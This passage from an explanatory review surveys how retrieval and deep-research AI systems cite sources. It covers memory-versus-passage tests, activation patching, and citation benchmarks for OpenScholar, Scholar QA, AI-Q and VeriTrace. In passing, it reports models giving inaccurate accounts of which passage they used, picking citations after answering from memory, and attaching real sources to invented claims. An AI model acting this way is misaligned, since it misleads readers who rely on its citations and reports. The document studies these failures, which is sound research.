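Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A program assigned the reward mainly by comparing the agent's final answer with a reference answer. The table shows the share of claims for which the citation moved to a relevant passage that had not been cited before.

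| Question collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences from the original model was statistically significant. R-Search was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more but could easily have missed a smaller one.

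It isn't surprising that the training made no clear difference, because under this training an agent that cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward if its answer is right. However, Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the results don't show how the agents cite passages they find themselves. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates don't cover quite the same questions.

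### Changing the fact in the passage

The planting test shows where a citation goes, but not where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test for this in *Cited but Unused*. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original number, it must have got it from memory, because it is no longer in the input.

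In one example, the researchers changed a date in passages about the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model still wrote, correctly, that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of the altered passages, which no longer supported that date. In another example, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated this false date, citing passages that supported it.

Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 800 questions each. Among the answers they could classify, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. These figures depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the date.

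| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B: answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they partly measured resistance to contradicting evidence. Results from earlier experiments of this type vary even more. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), one study found that models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers swapped names in a passage, while another found that they followed a fluently written false passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence.

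Small oversights can also distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Some answers are hard to place in either category. When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the date with citations but added that it seemed unusually high and might be an error. About a quarter of its answers included this kind of caveat. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

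### Do answers from memory look different?

In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore can't identify answers from memory by looking for missing citations.

Abbas and colleagues also tried entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, but these were no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary citations, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage and left no agreeing passage to pick. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing their number, a visible contradiction that the entailment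 models missed. By comparison, 96.5% of its cited answers from the passages did cite a passage containing their number. Searching the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35 answers from memory, with about 13 false alarms.

A model may be able to answer from memory and still take its answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Without changing the passages, it is therefore hard to tell which answers came from memory. The best method Abbas and colleagues tried compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, so it mostly detects whether the model could have answered from memory. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory.

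The test also has a more basic limit, which is that it creates a conflict between memory and source, while in normal use the two usually agree. A model that adopts a false date from the passage in the test might still rely on its memory, alone or together with the passage, when the two agree. The rates therefore measure how often the model follows its memory when the two conflict, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be higher or lower.

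Asking the model whether it used a source is not reliable either. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared models' own accounts with the measured influence of a passage on their multiple-choice answers. Before training on such comparisons, a model reported that the passage had influenced its answer in 98% of cases where it had, but also in 65% of cases where it had not. Training lowered the rate of false reports to between 21% and 38%, but the model then also failed to report some real influence.

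### What happens inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model a simple question with one short document. In the relevant version, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. In the irrelevant version, the document states a similar fact about something else. After the model has answered "Kampala", it should open a citation bracket in the first case and end the sentence with a full stop in the second.

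The researchers ran both versions and copied the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If the model then becomes more likely to cite, the values at that point affect citation. They measured the model's preference L as its raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop, and calculated

(L_patched − L_irrelevant) / (L_relevant − L_irrelevant).

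Suppose L is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of values into the irrelevant run raises L to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so those values restore half the difference.

Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is identical in both versions. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model detects whether the document mentions what the question asks about, and that this match strongly influences the decision to cite. Many components then contribute to that decision. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single one typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

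Directly strengthening or weakening these components also changed the model's citations. Multiplying the output of the components that favour citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, where questions need several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

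These interventions show that the components affect whether the model cites, but not that its citations became more faithful. When the researchers strengthened the components across the whole set of questions, the model cited more often with relevant documents but also slightly more often with irrelevant ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, so strengthening them could just as easily add a citation to an answer the model gave from memory.

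Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citation can run in parallel with answering, partly because the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The tests with irrelevant documents also didn't show exactly what triggers a citation. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help. If the model cited it for "Kampala", the match on "Uganda" would be enough to trigger a citation.

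### Which quote-first designs could prevent post-rationalisation?

None of these experiments tested a system that had to produce exact quotations before writing. Command R+ comes closest, because Cohere's standard procedure has it predict which documents are relevant and which to cite before it writes the answer. It still cited documents because of words planted in them, so choosing documents first is not enough to ensure that a model used the sources it cites.

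When a single prompt asks for quotations and then an answer, the model may arrive at an answer from memory based on the question alone, and can then select quotations that support it. This can happen even when the quotations are printed first or copied by software. These designs can therefore hide post-rationalisation, even if copying out the evidence sometimes changes the model's answer.

A stricter design gives the writer only the selected text. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) applies this to text classification: one model selects words, and another predicts the category from those words alone. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show that the selector can still determine the category itself. Their invented example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed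 that it's so short." A selector that has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews may classify this one as negative, then pass on only the word "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review negative too, and "Iran" never appears in the explanation.

A research pipeline could fail in the same way. The selector could start with an answer from memory, such as that a drug reduces mortality, and pass on only the sentences that support it, which the writer would then summarise accurately. A writer that is a language model can also add claims from memory. Separating selection from writing therefore prevents post-rationalisation only if the selector does not start with an answer and the writer relies on the sentences it receives.

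Developers could make the first condition more likely by asking the selector for all the relevant evidence, including conflicting passages, instead of asking it to support an answer. A small selector that knows little about the subject might also help, since the smallest model Abbas and colleagues tested answered from memory least often. Returning only source text, as ACL-Verbatim does, removes the writer and its memory, although the selection can still be one-sided. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to make the order explicit, with the system first making a prediction, then selecting evidence for it, then verifying it. Readers would then know that the quotation supports the answer but may not be where the answer came from.

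A pipeline with separate steps is also easier to test. Developers could change a number in the selected text before the writer receives it. If the writer still gives the original number, that number came from its memory or from text it was not meant to receive. To test the selector, they could change "lower mortality" to "higher mortality" in a key sentence of the source. A selector that chooses text for its relevance should still include that sentence, while one that chooses text to support an existing answer would tend to leave it out.

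## How accurate are the citations of literature-review systems that gather evidence first?

Literature-review systems use evidence-first designs on a much larger scale than the experiments described so far. They search millions of papers, select passages and then write answers of several hundred words or more. One of them is OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers tested the same model without sources, with sources and inside the full system, so we can see which citation errors disappear at each stage.

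### How OpenScholar writes an answer

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a process with six steps:

1. Retrieval. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, divided into passages of 250 words, and takes the 100 passages that best match the question. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and from a web search limited to academic sites.
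2. Reranking. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system keeps the top ten passages, with no more than three from any one paper, and gives some weight to how often other papers cite the source.
3. Draft. The language model writes an answer and puts passage numbers after its statements.
4. Self-feedback. The same model suggests up to three improvements, such as adding results from another type of task.
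5. Further retrieval. If a suggestion calls for missing content, the model writes a new query and the system adds the passages it finds. The model then revises the draft, one suggestion at a time.
6. Citation check. The model looks for claims that need a citation but don't have a suitable one, and inserts passage numbers.

The last step adds citations but doesn't delete sentences that no passage supports, so these stay in the answer uncited. If a passage happens to fit a sentence that the model wrote from memory, this step may cite the passage, which makes the citation post-rationalised.

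OpenScholar gathers evidence before writing but adds some citations afterwards, when it checks the draft. This check pushes the model to find a source for every claim, which could produce weak citations.

### GPT-4o with and without sources

Asai and colleagues wrote ScholarQABench, a benchmark for such systems that includes 100 computer science questions, each of which requires several papers to answer. The table shows how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did on these questions. Correctness is a score from 0 to 100 based mainly on points experts said an answer should contain.

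| Version | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 0.1 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| Full OpenScholar pipeline | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| Pipeline without reranking | 22.9 | 52.4 |
| Pipeline without self-feedback | 31.0 | 55.1 |
| Pipeline without the citation check | 30.6 | 55.6 |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o had to list the titles of its sources from memory. In computer science, it cited an average of 5.74 papers per answer, and 78.7% of them didn't exist. In biomedicine, 94.8% didn't exist. (The preprint's abstract gives a range of 78–90%, which doesn't include the biomedicine figure.) OpenScholar with a small trained model (8 billion parameters) invented none, because the model cites numbered passages from real papers.

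GPT-4o cited few real papers, and Asai and colleagues found that most of those papers' abstracts didn't support the claims. The comparison is a little unfair to the version without retrieval, because an abstract can leave out details that appear later in the paper, while the other versions could cite passages from the full text. But this is unlikely to explain much of the gap between 0.1 and 31.1.

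Retrieval thus eliminated invented titles, but citation F1 was still only 31.1. Combining papers seems to be part of the difficulty. GPT-4o with retrieval scored 73.7 on PubMedQA, where each yes-or-no question concerns a single paper. A sentence that draws on three papers needs three suitable citations, and a mistake in any of them can lower the score.

Giving a model more passages can also make its citations less accurate. When Asai and colleagues increased the number of passages they gave Llama 3.1 8B, its citation F1 fell as low as 10. A larger Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter model they trained stayed around 40. The small model still had all its earlier evidence, so its errors can't have come from a lack of sources. It probably failed to match claims to the right passages.

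### What each step contributes

Removing the reranker lowered GPT-4o's citation F1 the most, by 16.6 points, to below the score with simple retrieval. Removing self-feedback lowered it by 8.5 points, and removing the citation check lowered it by 8.9. These losses add up to 34 points, but the full pipeline scores only 8.4 points higher than simple retrieval, so the steps must depend on one another. For example, the citation check can only insert passages that the reranker has kept.

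Without the citation check, the pipeline did no better than simple retrieval. Much of its advantage in citation accuracy may therefore come from citations that the model added to finished sentences. Such citations would make the answer easier to verify without making its claims depend more on the evidence.

Asai and colleagues report that the check also improved correctness, from 55.6 to 57.7. However, 40% of the correctness score depends on general criteria, which include the presence of citations and excerpts, so adding citations could raise it even if the answer's content stayed the same.

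The results were different for the small trained model. Its citation F1 was 47.9 with the full pipeline, 44.0 without the citation check and 50.2 without self-feedback, so revising the draft seems to have made its citations slightly worse. Rewriting a sentence can separate it from the passage that supported it, but a difference of about two points could also be due to chance.

The figures used here come from the study's 2024 preprint, and some of them differ in the revised version that Nature published in February 2026. In the preprint, the trained model's correctness was 5% higher than GPT-4o's and 7% higher than that of PaperQA2, a competing system. Nature Asia (2026), in a Japanese summary of the published article, gives 6.1% and 5.5%. The average answer lengths for the two versions of OpenScholar also changed, from 716 and 579 words to 1,447 and 706, according to Times Higher Education's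 *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The citation scores may have changed too.

### "As accurately as human experts"

The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. In the preprint, this comparison uses 108 questions that researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote and answered themselves, spending nearly an hour on each answer.

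| | Words | Citations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| OpenScholar, trained 8B model | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The small model matched the experts, but more than half of the experts' citations failed the test. A program judged each sentence separately, although Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the citation supporting a sentence often appears in the next one. The program also required each citation to be necessary, so citing a second paper that confirms the first could count as an error.

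The experiment's implications for fabrication depend on why the experts scored low. If they cited well and the program was too strict, retrieval repaired most of GPT-4o's citations, because its precision with retrieval came within about six points of theirs. This would suggest that GPT-4o had invented references mainly because it had no real ones available. If the experts cited badly, the pipeline replaced invented sources with real ones that often don't support the text. Checking a sample of the experts' citations by hand would help settle which explanation is right.

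The preference ratings can't establish how accurate the citations are. Sixteen scientists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers 70% of the time, even though its citation scores were lower. They spent about five minutes on each comparison and mentioned citations in only 9% of a sample of 59 explanations. Asai and colleagues say the raters may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to citation accuracy.

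### PaperQA2 writes from summaries

PaperQA2 also collects evidence first, but it writes the answer from summaries instead of exact quotations. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes the original PaperQA as an agent with three tools, for finding papers, gathering evidence and answering the question. The agent can use the first two again if it decides it needs more evidence. When Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2, they used GPT-4o to rerank the passages, summarise them and write the answer.

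Each claim therefore goes through two paraphrases, and either can lose a qualifier. A string check can't catch the loss, because a summary isn't supposed to match the source word for word.

Even so, PaperQA2 had a citation F1 of 48.0 on the computer science questions, compared with 39.5 for OpenScholar with the same GPT-4o model. This doesn't show that summaries are better evidence than source passages. PaperQA2's answers were less than a quarter as long on the experts' questions, and shorter answers can avoid claims that are hard to support. Multiplying the number of citations by precision gives roughly 1.7 good citations per answer for PaperQA2 and 3.7 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. It's also unclear whether the program compared PaperQA2's claims with the original passages or with its summaries. A comparison with the summaries would miss any errors they introduced.

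### Ai2 Scholar QA writes from quotations

Ai2 Scholar QA is closer to the extract-then-write pipeline of Slobodkin and colleagues. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Ai2 Scholar QA* that the system retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and that a reranker keeps the best 50. The system then groups the passages by paper and adds each paper's abstract. A language model reads one paper at a time and copies the exact quotations that help answer the question. The system drops any paper that contains nothing relevant.

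The model then lists themes for the report and assigns quotations to them. Finally, it writes the report one section at a time, using the question, the section's quotations and the sections it has already written. Readers can click on a citation to see the quotations behind it.

The model can still draw on its memory at several points in this process. It chooses the themes independently of the quotations, so its knowledge may determine what the report covers. If a theme has no quotations, the model writes that section from memory and should cite it as "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues added this option after an earlier version, which could only summarise quotations, sometimes failed to answer the question.

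The label at least gives the model an alternative to citing an unsuitable paper. In OpenScholar, a claim from memory either gets a citation afterwards or stays uncited, and the reader can't tell where it came from. But the label is only useful if the model can recognise what it wrote from memory, and *Did the Model Use That?* found that models often report their use of a passage incorrectly.

The writer can also misstate a quotation. One user complained that a report said rats can obtain cholesterol from their diet, when its first source said rabbits can. In the 383 neutral or negative user comments that Singh and colleagues read, incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for more detail.

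### Why the citation scores disagree

Singh and colleagues compared their system with several others on the 100 computer science questions from ScholarQABench. The content score measures how many of the experts' points an answer covers.

| System | Content score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Scholar QA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 48.1 |
| STORM, which writes articles in the style of Wikipedia | 54.2 | 40.2 |
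| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 49.3 | 25.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 25.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 38.7 | 25.2 |

Scholar QA's citation scores are about twice OpenScholar's 25.9. But Asai and colleagues had measured OpenScholar's score at 39.5 with the same model and questions. PaperQA2's score fell further between the two evaluations, from 48.0 to 25.3, so it no longer had a clear lead over OpenScholar.

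One reason is that Asai and colleagues used a relatively small model trained to check attribution as the judge, while Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o with almost the same instructions. Two judges can disagree about how much evidence a passage must contain to support a claim. Two versions of the same judge can also differ. When Singh and colleagues replaced the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the November version, Scholar QA's content score rose from 58.0 to 67.3.

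The papers also count claims differently. Singh and colleagues treated every sentence as a claim. Asai and colleagues aimed to score only sentences that needed a citation, but in practice they just dropped those under 50 characters, many of which were headings. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, including five short headings, and citations support nine of them. Recall is 9/15, or 60%, without the headings and 9/20, or 45%, with them. If precision is 60% either way, counting the headings lowers F1 from 60% to 51%.

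PaperQA2 also had different papers, because each team gave it results from that team's own search system. We can't tell how much each of these changes contributed, so we can't conclude from Scholar QA's 48.1 and OpenScholar's original 39.5 that extracting quotations adds 8.6 points.

We also can't attribute the whole gap between 25.9 and 48.1 to the quotations, because Scholar QA used a different language model, search index and reranker, and considered 50 passages instead of ten. It also wrote in sections and could cite its own memory. Researchers could isolate the effect of the quotations by running Scholar QA twice with the same model and papers, giving the writing step only the quotations in one run and the full passages in the other.

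One comparison in the table is cleaner because the pipeline stayed the same. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the content score by 5.4 points but lowered the citation score by 4.0. The newer model apparently covered more of what the experts wanted but supported less of what it wrote.

### A newer benchmark with a different definition

The computer science part of ScholarQABench later became ScholarQA-CS2, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes the new version in a larger set of tests for comparing research agents. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ScholarQA-CS2 scores citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash first identifies the claims in a report. Citation recall is the share of claims with full support, and citation precision is the share of citations that give at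 least partial support.

These two measures can differ widely. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, most of Claude Opus 5's claims had only partial support. If we treat each claim's quotations as one citation, Opus would have a recall of about 37% and a precision close to 100%. OpenScholar defines precision more strictly, so the two benchmarks can give very different results for the same citations.

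The judge in ScholarQA-CS2 relies on excerpts that the systems supply. If a system alters an excerpt to fit the claim, the judge will find support unless someone also compares the excerpt with the paper. When a system gives only a title, the judge can award half credit based on that.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes Ai2's successor to OpenScholar, had to adapt this method. DR Tulu searches over several steps and marks the exact words each citation is meant to support, along with the identifier of a retrieved snippet, so the judge doesn't have to infer which claim a citation belongs to. But OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 provided only web addresses, so DR Tulu's developers downloaded the pages and used their text as evidence. Scores based on snippets and on whole pages are hard to compare, even with the same questions and judge, because a page has more room for supporting details than a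 snippet of a few sentences, but the judge might overlook a detail on a long page.

Hwang and colleagues found that the benchmark was better at ranking whole systems than at judging single answers. For individual answers, its overall score agreed only weakly with experts' preferences (a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts themselves chose the same ranking only 55% of the time. In an early look at the reports, Hwang and colleagues noticed that research systems strayed from the question more often than they made things up.

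### More recent models

GPT-4o's results are now historical, but newer models without a controlled set of sources may still invent papers. DeSci, a company that sells a research assistant called SciWeave, ran OpenScholar's public scoring program on questions in biomedicine and neuroscience. DeSci's *Zero hallucinated citations* gives these results:

| System | Papers not found in the index | Precision | Recall |
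|---|---|---|---|
| SciWeave | 0% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 31% | 27% |

DeSci counts a paper as invented if it isn't in the company's reference index, so some of the missing papers may be real. The test also comes from a company with a product to promote, and no independent group appears to have repeated it.

If we nevertheless accept the figures, GPT-5.2 appears surprisingly accurate when it cites a real paper. Out of every 100 citations, about 41 led to a paper in the index and 40 passed the test for support, so nearly all the real papers would have supported their claims. That was far from true of GPT-4o. The difference may be a real improvement, or it may result from how DeSci matched papers and averaged the scores. SciWeave invented nothing, but 52% of its citations still failed the test. The experts' failure rate in the OpenScholar study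 was similar, although the questions were different.

A system can also support every claim and still cite the wrong literature. One scientist who compared answers about cooling tiny levitated particles noticed that OpenScholar had cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques. *TaxoBench* (2026) measured how well research agents could find the papers that experts had cited on a topic. The best of seven agents, based on OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of them, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25.1%. Some of the other papers the agents listed may have been reasonable choices. Citation precision and recall can't show whether a system chose the right literature, because they assess only the claims and citations in its answer.

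## In an agent that divides the work, at which step do errors enter?

A citation score for a finished report combines the errors of every step that produced it. In AI-Q, an open deep research agent from Nvidia, a planner drafts an outline. Several researchers then search the web, and each writes a short note with citations. Software also compiles a numbered list of "verified sources", with each page's title and address. An orchestrator then writes the report from the outline, the notes and the list.

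### Errors that pass from note to report

A sentence can match a note exactly and still be unsupported by the source. Hirsch and colleagues give an example from AI-Q. The search service summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for activity near the Moon. Its summary added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases, which wasn't on any of the pages. A researcher repeated this in a note and cited the pages. The orchestrator then reported the plan with the same citations, which matched the note but pointed to real articles that didn't support the claim.

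Rewording can also make an invention harder to spot. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator kept the citation but wrote only that such schedules were available, leaving out the commands that a reader could have tried and found didn't work.

Citation numbers can cause errors even when every note is correct. In AI-Q, each note numbers its own sources from 1. Suppose two researchers return these lists:

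| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Note A | Study of patient records | The drug's label |
| Note B | Trial of a different drug | Study of patient records |

If the orchestrator copies "lower mortality in patients over 65 [1]" from note A but takes its reference list from note B, the citation leads to a trial of a different drug. MS-Agent, another open system, avoids this mix-up by giving each note a unique code, such as 02e74b. But its final reports sometimes cite these codes, which readers can't look up, instead of the web pages.

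### How the researchers traced errors

Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions, in May 2026. They used 20 of the questions. For each question, they sampled up to ten sentences from each type of agent, and GPT-5 mini compared each sentence with the material that agent had received. It applied four tests in order and stopped at the first failure:

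1. It copied out every passage in the input that supported the sentence. If these passages didn't fully support it, the error was a hallucination.
2. It removed passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the agent had relied on uncited input.
3. It looked for the sentence's own citations. If there were none, the error was an uncited output.
4. It kept only the passages whose sources the sentence cited. If these weren't enough, the citations were insufficient.

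For example, one AI-Q note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator left out the citation when it paraphrased the note, producing an uncited output. In another report, the orchestrator took figures for the average duration of central banks' reserve portfolios (a measure of interest-rate risk) from one World Bank document but cited a different one, so its citations were insufficient.

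The software traced errors in the final report by starting with sentences that their cited pages didn't support. It tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passed, the software tested the agent that had written the supporting passage, and so on until it found a fault or reached a web page.

Human annotators checked the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. They saw each sentence in its report, along with the plan, notes and source list, and labelled it with one of the four errors, "no issues" or "doesn't need citations". Two annotators labelled each sentence (kappa 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The software matched the annotators on the label 76% of the time and on the supporting sentences 75% of the time.

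Hirsch and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to compare the notes with the original pages. The instructions said that they didn't need to open links and that every question concerned only the text supplied. Annotators who followed these instructions would have marked the Space Force sentence as correct. The software used page text saved during the search only to check the final report's citations and the search results. It compared AI-Q's notes with the excerpts and summaries that the researchers had received, so a true detail from elsewhere on a page could count as a hallucination.

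Similarly, parts of a final sentence about what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food weren't in the orchestrator's input, but some of those parts were on the cited page. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the subject.

### Error rates at each step

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or excerpts with an error, judged against each agent's own input.

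| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter | no such step | 61.6% | no such step |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's planner had an error rate of 22.0%, not counting missing citations, which its plans omit by design.

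Agents made far fewer errors when they handled one page at a time. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise each page separately, while the search service in AI-Q combines up to three pages. Many of the errors may therefore enter when sources are combined, but the systems also use different models for this step.

The next table shows which agent the software blamed for errors in the final reports.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
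|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors blamed on the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors blamed on earlier agents | 15.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, as a share of all errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's researchers had the highest error rate in their system, yet the software attributed only 14.8% of the final errors to them. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in their notes. Another is that the software traces errors backwards and stops at the first fault. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the software attributes the error to the orchestrator without checking the note. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was at fault, whether or not the note was also wrong.

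The choice of model may matter as much as the step. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2, and its researchers run on a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B. TrajectoryKit uses a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything, and hallucinations account for most of its errors at every step. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge they would need to run the same model in every role to separate the effect of the model from that of the step.

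*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found more risk in the later steps, although its tasks had short answers instead of cited reports. It covered 2,790 runs from two agent frameworks and three models. Experts reviewed errors that AI models had proposed and labelled each stage of a run. Searching was common but had a relatively low error rate, while the rates for making decisions and finalising the answer were much higher. Even among runs with a correct final answer, 36.9% contained a harmful error.

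Finding the first error automatically is still difficult. On 1,000 of these runs, the best method that Wang and colleagues tested identified the first faulty stage only 24.1% of the time.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then separately tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages those notes cited. According to their description, the notes normally come with these excerpts attached, so the change mainly gave the orchestrator less text. In the second, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

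| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Instruction to the orchestrator | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

(The ± figures are standard errors.)

Both changes raised recall by about five points with almost no effect on quality. The gains are small compared with the standard errors, and Hirsch and colleagues don't report a standard error for the differences. Repeating the experiment with more questions would therefore be useful.

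The instruction also seems to have replaced some errors with others. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other citation errors rose from 22% to 47%. If the number of these other errors had stayed the same, the orchestrator's total errors would have had to fall by more than half, which doesn't fit a five-point gain in recall. The orchestrator probably added citations that didn't cover everything in the sentence to sentences it would otherwise have left uncited.

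### VeriTrace's evidence store

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, describe an agent that changes the same hand-offs more thoroughly. It carries exact quotations from the search through to the writing:

1. A reader model extracts findings from each page, with a quotation of 200 to 500 characters for each one. The system drops findings that have no supporting quotation.
2. Software puts the quotations in an evidence store, along with the page's address and the question each one helps answer. Every page gets a single number for the whole run, which prevents the clash between notes A and B.
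3. An outline planner divides the report into sections. For each section, another planner lists the claims to make and assigns two to five evidence numbers to each.
4. A writer receives the claims and the quotations assigned to them. Software deletes any citation number that doesn't belong to that section's evidence.

This should prevent citations to pages the agent never read, and it gives the writer the source's own words. But the section planner works without the quotations, using only summaries of the findings and a list of evidence numbers with the question each one addresses. It could plan the claim "the drug reduces mortality" and assign the patient-record study because it concerns mortality. The writer would then receive the study's exact words, "associated with lower mortality", together with a claim that already overstates them. The prompts include a step to check each finding against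 its quotation before storing it, but no similar step for the planner's claims.

The writer also receives more information than the design suggests, since its prompt includes summaries of the findings and the end of the previous sections. When the software deletes a citation number, it keeps the claim. In a report on how governments invest, for example, the section planner assigned source 64 to a claim about Norway pausing decisions to exclude companies from its fund. The source didn't belong to that section, so the software removed the number and passed the claim to the writer.

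On DeepResearch Bench, VeriTrace's citations were more accurate than those of some systems, such as ByteDance's Doubao (52.9%), but less accurate than those of the four other systems in this table:

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace, Qwen3.5-27B | 68.5% | 134 |
| VeriTrace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.3% | 236 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 75.0% | 40 |
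| FS-Researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 140 |
| WebWeaver, Qwen3-235B | 78.3% | 167 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 78.3% | 165 |

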